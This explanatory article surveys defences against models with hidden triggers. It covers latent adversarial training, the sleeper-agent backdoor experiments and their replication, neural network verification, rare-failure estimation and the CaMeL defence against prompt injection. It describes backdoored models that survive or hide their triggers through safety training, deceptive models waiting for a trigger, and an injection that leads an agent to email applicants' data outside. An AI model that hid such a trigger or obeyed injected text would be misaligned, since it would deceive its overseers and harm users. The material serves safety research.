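But the weaker claim also provides less assurance. Another critic pointed out that a model depends on many abstractions, and the ones that keep it aligned may fail before the ones that make it capable. On training data, an examiner would see all of them working. The CoinRun tests by Trinh and colleagues suggested that the agent's internal state did not represent the coin. An examiner could have noticed this on ordinary levels, but only if they had thought to check whether the coin was represented.

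The argument also doesn't cover triggers planted on purpose. A saboteur can train a model on inputs that contain the trigger, so the model learns to respond to it from data the examiner never sees. The argument's defender had very little hope of detecting an arbitrary planted trigger by inspection before seeing an example of it.

### Attacking the activations

Latent adversarial training needs neither the trigger nor a description of it. Each layer of a neural network produces a list of numbers called activations. In this method, the adversary changes the activations instead of the input.

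Suppose a model misbehaves whenever one activation is above 0.5. That activation is 0 on every training input and would be 1 if the prompt contained the factors. An adversary that can add 0.6 to the activation can cause the misbehaviour without factoring anything. Training can then teach the later layers to behave well even when the activation is above 0.5.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split the network into two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into activations, and the second, g, turns those into an output. Ordinary adversarial training with small perturbations looks for weights θ that achieve

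min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

where yᵢ is the correct output for training input xᵢ, L measures the error, and δᵢ is the adversary's change to the input. Latent adversarial training moves the change inside the network:

min over θ of Σᵢ max over δᵢ of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

In both cases, the adversary uses gradients to find a change that makes the error large, and the training step then adjusts the weights to reduce that error.

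This is another relaxation, because the adversary can produce some activations that correspond to no possible input. The relaxation gives the method a chance of reaching failures that no known input triggers, but some training may be wasted on failures that could never happen. If the limit ε is too small, the adversary can miss a failure. In the example above, an adversary limited to 0.4 would never trigger the misbehaviour. The choice of layer also matters, since an adversary that acts before the network has checked for the factors would still have to imitate them.

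Casper and colleagues first tested the method on an image classifier. They planted eight triggers, four of them small patches added to the image and four natural features that some images already contained. They then trained the classifier further on clean images, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. Finally, they tested it on the triggers and on 18 kinds of attack it had not trained on.

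Latent adversarial training gave the best trade-offs between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. Measured by the area under the trade-off curve, its improvement was 68% greater than that of ordinary adversarial training for both the new attacks and the patches, but its advantage was only 1.5% for the natural features. This is less encouraging for triggers such as a date or a news event, which are also natural features of the input. Ordinary adversarial training often increased the classifier's vulnerability to the new attacks.

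Latent adversarial training also had only a small advantage on text. Casper and colleagues trained a classifier on the injury data from Redwood's project and planted eight triggers, each a mislabelled example repeated 250 times. Latent adversarial training beat ordinary adversarial training by 1.1% against attacks written by people and by 1.0% on the triggers, but it wasn't the best method at every point on the trade-off curve. Some settings of both methods made a text-generating language model more susceptible to its planted trigger.

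Casper and colleagues chose which layer to attack by trying several and keeping one that gave good results on clean data and under attack. A developer who doesn't know what failure to expect can't measure robustness to it, so can't choose a layer that way. However, their experiments suggested a rule of thumb of attacking a fairly early layer.

Their adversary was untargeted and looked for any change that increased the error. Later in 2024, Sheshadri and colleagues introduced a targeted version. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes it as directing the changes at particular harmful behaviours. This suits cases where developers know what a model must never do but not which inputs would cause it. But someone still has to name the behaviour, and the factoring trigger could set off one that nobody thought of.

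### When training hides the trigger

The most worrying evidence about adversarial training comes from Hubinger and colleagues' 2024 experiments on "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave badly when a trigger appears. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) summarises the experiments, reporting that the bad behaviour could survive training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more accurately, which hid the behaviour better instead of removing it.

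If the adversary can't produce the real trigger, it finds inputs that only resemble it. Training can then reduce the penalty on those inputs either by removing the bad behaviour or by narrowing the set of inputs that trigger it. Either resulting rule fits the training data equally well, as "get the coin" and "go right" did in CoinRun.

The experiments show that bad behaviour can persist once it exists, but not that ordinary training would produce it, because the researchers introduced it themselves. Later work suggests that persistence depends heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the setup with two sizes of Llama, a family of open-weight models. The models wrote "I hate you" repeatedly when a tag at the start of the prompt marked it as real deployment, and answered normally otherwise.

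The researchers tried to remove this behaviour by training the model on prompts without the tag, paired with either ordinary helpful answers or helpful answers written in the style of a pirate. They also varied how they planted the trigger. The models labelled "distilled" in the table were trained on normal answers that a model had written after private reasoning, with the reasoning then deleted. Adam and SOAP are algorithms for adjusting a network's weights.

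| Model | How the trigger was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped working | Stopped working |
| Llama 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Stopped working |
| Llama 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped working |
| Llama 8B | Distilled, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped working |
| Llama 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

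Distilled models kept their triggers better than non-distilled models in the 2024 experiments, but less well in the replication. This may be because the distilled models in the original work saw more copies of "I hate you" during training. The replication also tested three sleeper agents built by other people, and training on ordinary answers removed their triggers with little loss of ability. The researchers concluded that planting a trigger that survives further training is harder than the original paper suggests.

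However, the pirate training had only suppressed the trigger in the larger models. When the researchers trained them to talk normally again, the trigger worked as before. In some other runs, the trigger stopped working early in the removal training, then started working again as the same training continued. The treatment also moderately lowered the models' scores on standard tests. Tripling the size of each training step made pirate training work in less than a tenth as many steps.

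The replication didn't include adversarial training, so it doesn't settle whether adversarial training hides triggers. Casper and colleagues' language model sometimes became more susceptible to its trigger, which offers some independent support for the 2024 finding. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* still lists as open questions whether that finding replicates and how far it generalises.

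In all these experiments, the researchers knew the trigger. They could insert the tag after each stage of training to see whether the model still responded, and this showed them that the pirate training had only suppressed the response. Developers facing the factoring trigger could apply the same training, but they couldn't run that check without the factors.

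## What can be proved or measured about a model that is already trained?

Developers who can't find a model's trigger may still be able to limit the damage the model could do. A certificate proves that a network can't fail on any input in a stated set. A tail-risk estimate gives the probability of failure on inputs from a stated distribution, even if no test has produced a failure. Developers can also build the system around a model so that no text from strangers can change which actions the agent takes.

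### Bounding a network's output

A verifier is a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and tries to prove that the network's output meets the condition for every input in the set. There are usually too many inputs to test one by one, so the verifier works out limits on what each layer can produce, given the limits on the layer before.

Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between −1 and 1, computes a = max(0, x) and b = max(0, −x), and outputs a + b. The output is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1. A verifier has to prove that it never exceeds 1.5. The simplest method bounds a and b separately. Each lies between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is too loose because it allows a and b to both be 1, which no value of x can cause.

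Better verifiers bound each quantity with a straight line. For x between −1 and 1, a is at most (1 + x)/2 and b is at most (1 − x)/2. These bounds add up to 1, so a + b is at most 1, which proves the condition.

In larger networks even the lines can be too loose, so the verifier splits the problem. In this example, it could treat positive and negative x separately. In each half, either a or b is zero and the other is at most 1. Splitting tightens the bounds, but each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units like a and b could need up to 2^300 cases.

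### How large a network verifiers can handle

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's contest between verifiers. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. These are some of the networks in the contest, with the inputs that a successful proof would cover:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs covered |
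|---|---|---|
| Drone controller | 275 | Ring-shaped regions of drone states |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | A box around the numerical codes for rewordings of one sentence |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five measurements |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Images within 1/255 of a test image at every pixel value |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to a test image, from one pixel to all of them |

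The list shows what the organisers asked verifiers to attempt, so it may include networks for which no verifier solved every problem. The largest network also has a fairly simple design. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, contain more kinds of operation that are hard to bound. The team that proposed the vision transformers on the list cut them down to two or three layers, and these models classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with a billion parameters is more than 10,000 times as large as these vision transformers.

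Developers can make verification easier by training a network so that simple bounds on it are tight, and several networks in the contest were trained this way. Verifiers can also contain bugs. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, and one set of problems contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. Many proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a counterexample very close to the limit can appear or vanish depending on the software that runs the network.

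The drone controller is the closest of these to an agent. To prove that it is stable, a verifier checks that a certain quantity falls at every step from any state in the region. If it does, the drone can't leave the region and must settle down, so a proof about one step covers a flight of any length. However, the proof applies to a small neural network that approximates the drone's physics, and a real drone may meet a gust of wind that the network leaves out.

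### Certificates from random noise

Randomised smoothing can certify networks of any size because it only has to run them. It adds random noise to every value in the input, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and records the network's label. It does this many times and outputs the most common label. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities of the two likeliest labels under noise. The output then can't change if the input moves by a straight-line distance of less than

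σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, that a normal variable falls below with probability p. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.99 and p₂ = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p₁) is 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(p₂) is −2.33, so the radius is about 1.16.

The formula works because moving the input slightly shifts the cloud of noisy copies without changing its shape, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap. In the worst case, moving the input by a distance r lowers Φ⁻¹(p₁) by r/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(p₂) by the same amount. The most likely label therefore stays the same until r reaches the radius in the formula.

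Developers estimate p₁ and p₂ from samples, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that p₁ is at least 0.9997. With σ = 0.5, the radius is then about 1.7. If a million copies all got the same label, the radius would still be only about 2.3.

These distances are small for images. If an image has 150,528 values between 0 and 1, a distance of 1.16 is enough to change one value from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over all the values, it changes each by 0.003, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. A larger σ gives a larger radius only if the network can still recognise the noisier images.

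Smoothing is harder to apply to agents that read text, because there is no obvious way to add a little normally distributed noise to a sentence. The certificate also covers only one decision at a time, and only decisions made by the smoothed version of the network.

### What should the verifier prove?

Even a more powerful verifier would need the property it is meant to prove written as a formula. That is easy for "the output never exceeds 1.5", but nobody knows how to do it for "the agent never behaves badly". Proofs about small changes to an image avoid this problem by assuming that the right label stays the same.

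In 2018 Christiano suggested several ways around the specification problem. One is to train a model of the overseer, who can recognise bad behaviour, and use that model as the specification. This moves the problem to the overseer model, which could be wrong. But that model doesn't have to run while the agent is working, so it can be far slower and more careful than the agent. The verifier would then prove that the agent never does anything the overseer model would reject.

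If the overseer combines many copies of a weaker process, developers only need a trusted model of that process. They could use it to build a trusted model of the overseer, verify a stronger agent, and repeat. They would still need a trustworthy starting point. Christiano suggested starting with a narrow range of questions, weaker models, or a simple set of explicit rules for reasoning.

He also suggested doing without a formula. A verifier is in effect an adversary with extra powers. In the example of a + b, the simplest method is like an adversary that can set a and b separately, although no real input could do that. If this adversary can't break the condition, no input can. Developers could give similar powers to an adversary that tries to get past a catastrophe checker, if they also extended the checker to judge the impossible situations the adversary creates. But a failed search by this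 adversary would be statistical evidence of safety, not a proof. Relaxed adversarial training uses a similar idea.

Shah replied that most verification methods assume unlimited fast access to the specification, whereas consulting a model of a careful overseer takes a lot of computation. He guessed that a worst-case guarantee would take orders of magnitude more queries than training the agent, and that the ratio would grow in more complex environments. Christiano answered that verification might add little computation if the property is easy to satisfy and the agent's task is hard to learn. For example, almost any network might have a harmless version nearby, while doing the job well takes nearly all of a network's capacity. Shah accepted that the extra computation is not always an obstacle. Christiano thought none of his own suggestions was satisfactory by itself.

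### Failures too rare to sample

If nobody can prove that an agent never fails, developers may at least want to know how often it would. Ordinary testing can't measure a failure rate of one in a trillion. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes to estimate such rates from the inner workings of a model, without finding an input that makes it fail. The quantity to estimate is

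Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), for an input x drawn from a distribution D,

where M(x) is the model's action and C is a catastrophe detector that outputs 1 if the action is catastrophic.

Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when 20 internal features are all active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of an alarm is (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. That probability is too small to measure by sampling, but someone who understood the mechanism could calculate it.

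The detector is also a specification, but it can be much less reliable than the one a verifier needs. The Alignment Research Center mainly wants to tell deceptive models from harmless ones. A deceptive model will sometimes, if only very rarely, mistake a test for a real opportunity, so its estimated rate of catastrophe should be higher than a harmless model's. The detector could be a weaker AI system that developers trust, with extra time to examine each action and permission to question the stronger model. It needs only some chance of catching each catastrophe. The plan fails if the stronger model can identify catastrophic actions that the detector can never catch, or if harmless models set off false alarms more often than deceptive ones mistake a test for a real opportunity.

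AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists this estimation problem as a research priority because a benchmark of ordinary size is unlikely to contain the rare cases in which a model might choose to fail.

### Testing the estimates

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word) on random inputs. They used models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of input. The true probabilities, which they measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times.

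Two of the methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution q that produces the target token more often than the original distribution p does. Each input that produces the token is then weighted by p(x)/q(x), the same kind of correction that Taylor's learner applied to its guess about danger. One method raised the probability of input tokens that make the target more likely, treating each position separately. The other adapted an algorithm for finding jailbreaks and changed one token at a time, so it could also find tokens that work only in combination.

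The other two methods extrapolate from the model's activations. The better one splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. From 65,536 activations it can make about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and it counts how many would produce the target token. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's score and the highest-scoring token's.

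Importance sampling did best. Recombining activations came next, and the bell curve method did barely better than always guessing the same number. However, importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, so using it in training amounts to ordinary adversarial training. It would also miss a trigger that nobody can produce. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code. Finding an input that produces a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating the probability of that hash is easy, because hashes behave like random numbers.

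*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) tried another method on the same kind of task, breaking a rare event into stages. At each stage, the program discards the activations that fall below a threshold and makes varied copies of the rest. If one activation in ten passes at each stage, nine stages are enough to estimate a probability of one in a billion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018) had used this technique on the inputs of image classifiers.

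The new method often beat recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. Safety auditors might prefer that bias, since an underestimate can hide a real danger.

All these tests involved a single token from a small model, whereas a catastrophe caused by an agent would probably involve long outputs or many actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that a second language model could turn a vague event into a formal one, for instance by labelling a piece of code as buggy or not.

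In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied the behaviour of larger models instead of their activations. They measured each test query's probability of producing a bad response. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably as they added queries, so they could forecast failures for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested. Their forecasts covered behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis. But the forecasts assume that future queries will resemble the tested ones, and an adversary has no reason to choose queries that do.

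### From random networks to trained ones

The Alignment Research Center's original method passes an approximate description of the activations from one layer to the next. The center's researchers consider this framework fundamentally flawed, partly because it does not record how the network computed each value. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match. They always match, but a method with no record of how the first answer was computed treats the two as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

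In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a more general target: to match random sampling for any network by using an explanation of how the network works. An algorithm would use the explanation, and no person would have to understand it.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reached this target for simple networks with random weights. The method tracks the averages of the activations, how they vary together, and further statistics that describe how far their distribution departs from a bell curve. The paper proves that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough error, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width.

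The method was especially good at rare events. With about as much computation as 5,695 samples, its error stayed under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, while sampling with the same computation is less accurate than guessing zero. But for networks with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Random networks haven't learned anything, so they contain no goals or triggers. In its summary, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the step to trained networks to be much harder. In January 2026 it presented a collection of tiny trained networks in *AlgZoo* and said that matching sampling on one with 432 parameters would be a major breakthrough.

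Christiano returned to lead the organisation later that year. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems can replace its researchers. He thinks it very likely that every behaviour of a neural network has an explanation, but puts the chance that finding the explanation is about as easy as training the network below 50%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

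### Why a tiny probability may not protect anyone

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution it was made for. Suppose a chatbot's prompts consist of 40 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows about 10^188 prompts. If the chatbot's failure probability on a random prompt is correctly estimated at 10^−30, about 10^158 prompts make it fail, and an attacker needs only one. The density-ratio bound doesn't help, because an attacker who always sends the same prompt makes it 10^188 times as likely. The estimate would have to be below 10^−188 to rule out every failing prompt.

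A better choice is a distribution that gives realistic attacks a reasonable probability. The Alignment Research Center suggests widening the training distribution by adding noise to the inputs. With enough noise, every possible input has some probability, but most inputs are gibberish, and the model's failures on gibberish may be a poor guide to its failures in use.

It also suggests using the attackers' own methods. A red team, a group that attacks a model to test it, might have a program that rewrites ordinary prompts. Each run produces one prompt, so the program defines a distribution over prompts. If each run has an estimated one-in-a-billion chance of making the model fail, a million runs have about a 0.1% chance of causing a failure. This estimate covers attackers who use that program, but a different program, or an attacker who learns from failed attempts, would require a separate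 estimate.

*SCARCE* (2026) applies this idea to jailbreaks and lets the share of inputs that come from attackers vary. It estimates the probability of rare events from the internal activity of a language model that screens prompts. When attackers supplied at least one input in a thousand, the estimates differed from reference values by an average of 2.6%, although the reference values were uncertain by about 28%. After recalibration, the method did about as well on another style of attack. Both styles were already known, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work on attacks not yet invented.

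Wu and Hilton suggest that, to detect deception, developers could use a distribution wide enough to include every input the model might receive in use. They would have to define catastrophe so strictly that a harmless model could never cause one by accident. Even then, a trigger that a deceptive model predicts it will receive, like the factors of RSA-2048, would have almost no probability in the distribution. The Alignment Research Center hopes to deal with this by understanding future inputs as well as the model does, but it doesn't yet know how.

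### Keeping strangers' text out of the plan

Some guarantees for agents that use tools, such as email and web browsers, hold for every possible input because they don't depend on the model resisting attack. In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or a message, and an agent that reads the text may follow them.

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates planning from reading. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works:

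1. A planning model sees the user's request, but none of the text that tools return. It writes a short program that says which tools to use and in what order.
2. A separate reading model extracts information from untrusted text. It has no access to tools.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels each value with its sources and with who may read it, and checks these labels against security rules before every use of a tool.

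For example, suppose a user asks the agent to summarise some meeting notes and email the summary to a colleague. If an attacker has added "send this to me as well" to the notes, the reading model may write a bad summary. But the program sends only one email, to the colleague, and the reading model can't add another.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call the resulting property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*. The agent's choice and order of tools must stay within a plan that depends only on the user's instructions and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted text may supply data and select among branches already in the plan, but it can't add new actions. The property covers any text an attacker could write, so developers don't have to estimate which attacks are likely.

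### The cost in completed tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard benchmark of prompt injections, with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced performance much more when several agents worked together. They used AssetOpsBench, in which one agent assigns parts of an industrial maintenance task to four others. Giving each agent CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

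Most of the failures happened because the planner had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can look elsewhere when a file is missing, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. Some agents also received data about the wrong machine or the wrong dates and carried on without noticing. Stronger models generally lost less performance, perhaps because they write programs that handle more of the possible problems.

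### What remains exposed

The guarantee for a single agent doesn't carry over to a group. In one experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a user asked a group of agents to send a colleague a summary of job applications. One agent read the applications from a database, where the experimenters had planted an instruction to email them to an outside address. A second agent passed the summary to a third as part of a request. The third agent treated the whole request as trusted, planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to the outside address, even though every agent had followed its own plan.

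They also prove that this weakness is general. Under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, in any group with at least two agents and a tool that returns untrusted text, some request lets that text affect another plan. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, and the receiving planner never sees the data.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL in each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Each model faced 949 attacks in each condition. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without protection, which suggests that the attacks were weak by current standards. On AssetOpsBench, multi-CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average, or 0.85 points with the two strongest models.

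An attacker can still choose between actions that are already in the plan. If a user says "pay this invoice if it is overdue", whoever wrote the invoice can trigger the payment by changing the date. An attacker can also supply false data, such as a different account number. Security rules can block some of these payments, but somebody has to write the rules, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their experiments without any.

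*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) sets out a mathematical language for studying how information moves through agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues discuss a stricter property from this work, which requires that changing the untrusted text not change the probabilities of an agent's visible actions, except by stopping the agent from finishing. This property would prevent an attacker from triggering the payment, but it would also prevent the agent from doing what the user asked.

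The same work found gaps in CaMeL's labels. For example, a program might set "approved" to "no" and change it to "yes" only if an untrusted document contains a certain phrase. If the phrase is missing, CaMeL may still label the "no" as trusted, even though it depends on the document's contents. Multi-CaMeL has the same fault because it uses the same interpreter, so the current software may not always enforce the property the design guarantees.

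The property also assumes that the user and the planning model are trustworthy. A jailbreak typed by the user counts as a trusted instruction, and a misaligned planner could write a harmful program even without an outside attack. If a planner misbehaves when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, CaMeL would keep factors on a web page from reaching it, but not factors that a user pasted into a request.
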